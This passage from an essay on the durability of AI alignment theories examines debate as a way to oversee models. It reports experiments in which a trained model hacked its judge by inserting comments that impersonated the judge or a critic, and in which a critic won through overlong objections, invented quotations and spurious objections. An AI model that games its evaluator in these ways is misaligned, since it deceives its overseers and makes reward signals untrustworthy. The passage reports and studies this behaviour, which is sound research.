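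A proof can also be wrong, as happened with this theorem. An earlier preprint by Brown-Cohen and colleagues defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem incorrect. Three of the present authors found the error and fixed it by using each claim's overall probability instead. The 2023 main theorem for judges whose answers vary has a computer-checked proof, which protects it against this kind of error.

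### What trained debaters did

If the pattern from the earlier cases holds, the assumption that the judge is accurate should fail first. Each debater gets more reward by misleading the judge whenever that is easier than being right, so if there is a way to mislead the judge, training will produce debaters that use it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, using a weaker Gemini model with fixed weights as the judge. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned more when the judge rejected the solution.

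The baseline model learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or a critic. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, the judge remained reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with debate, 72.6% for the baseline and 77.3% for training with an answer key. The larger benefit of debate was that accuracy stayed near its peak, which matters because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

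But debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. Without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every question. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to hacking the judge unless developers restrict the players. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solution. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

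The critic often lacked a good way to win honestly. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. In a separate test it learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately, so it didn't lack knowledge. This is evidence against the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, at least with this judge.

The judge assumption therefore failed as expected. The equilibrium assumption fit the pattern less well. I would have expected it to fail too, because developers have good reasons to use cheap training methods that don't guarantee an equilibrium, but training did seem to settle. Kenton and colleagues played earlier versions of each debater against later ones, and after about 40% of training neither side clearly improved or cycled. Training settled on a critic that almost never conceded, even though it was instructed to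 confirm correct solutions. Under these rules the critic gained nothing by agreeing, unlike the agents in the 2018 proposal, who could both give the same answer.

These experiments tested the assumptions more than the theorems. The debate consisted of one solution and one objection, with nothing split into smaller claims. The judge was also a language model, and people may be harder to fool. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports such a difference. It also cites a proof that systematic errors by the judge could let dishonest debaters win, and suggests panels of varied judges as a remedy. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studied debate without training the debaters, and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The debaters in the theorems are far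 more capable than the judge, so they easily meet this condition.

### A hardness conjecture that fell

Some results in computer science hold only if certain problems are hard to solve, and one of the main assumptions of this kind, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. The hypothesis was that any algorithm for 3-SAT must take time $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c > 0$, where $n$ is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another refutation. Many proofs that other problems are hard had relied on the hypothesis, according to *The Exponential Time Refutation*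 (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity.

The main debate theorems don't assume that any problem is hard. The example of an obfuscated argument does assume that factoring large numbers is hard, but it needs only that no method can do so in polynomial time. Mathematicians already knew factoring methods that take less than exponential time, and these don't contradict that assumption.

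The new algorithm wouldn't help a debater in practice either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to trying every possibility unless the input has at least $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store. Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the standard method for such problems.

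A proof that P = NP would matter much more, but that question is still open. If the proof gave a usable algorithm, Bob could efficiently find any false claim that is easy to recognise once pointed out. He could factor Alice's number and name the range that contains a factor, and much of the obfuscated arguments problem would disappear.

### Forgotten theories and weak claims

Any comparison like this may be biased, because people remember the theories that lasted. Dozens of forgotten theories may also have made modest assumptions about data or proxies. If so, modest assumptions might last no better than ambitious ones.

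The cases include failures, such as uniform convergence and the path norm. The comparison is also between assumptions, and a single theory can contain some that lasted and some that didn't. Kwa and colleagues' work on KL penalties still applies to RLHF but not to a recipe without a penalty. Including failures and comparing assumptions reduces the selection bias but doesn't remove it, because all these theories were well known enough for someone to test. A fairer study would list every alignment theory paper from, say, 2016 to 2018 before checking how any of them fared.

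A more serious objection is that weak claims last because they have so little content. This is at least partly true of the four kinds of Goodhart failure and of Skalse and colleagues' theorem.

The theorem for prover-estimator debate needs to assume stable arguments to show that an honest prover can win, but not to show that a dishonest prover can't. The second result is more likely to last because it assumes less. But a judge who rejected every argument would also stop every dishonest prover, so the second result is useful only alongside the first, which needs the stronger assumption.

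Still, a theory that assumes little can lead to substantial conclusions. Coverage theory assumes little about the learner, yet it led to a useful fine-tuning method. The formula for best-of-n sampling had little theory behind it, but it correctly predicted results beyond the range of the data used to choose it, where it could easily have been wrong.
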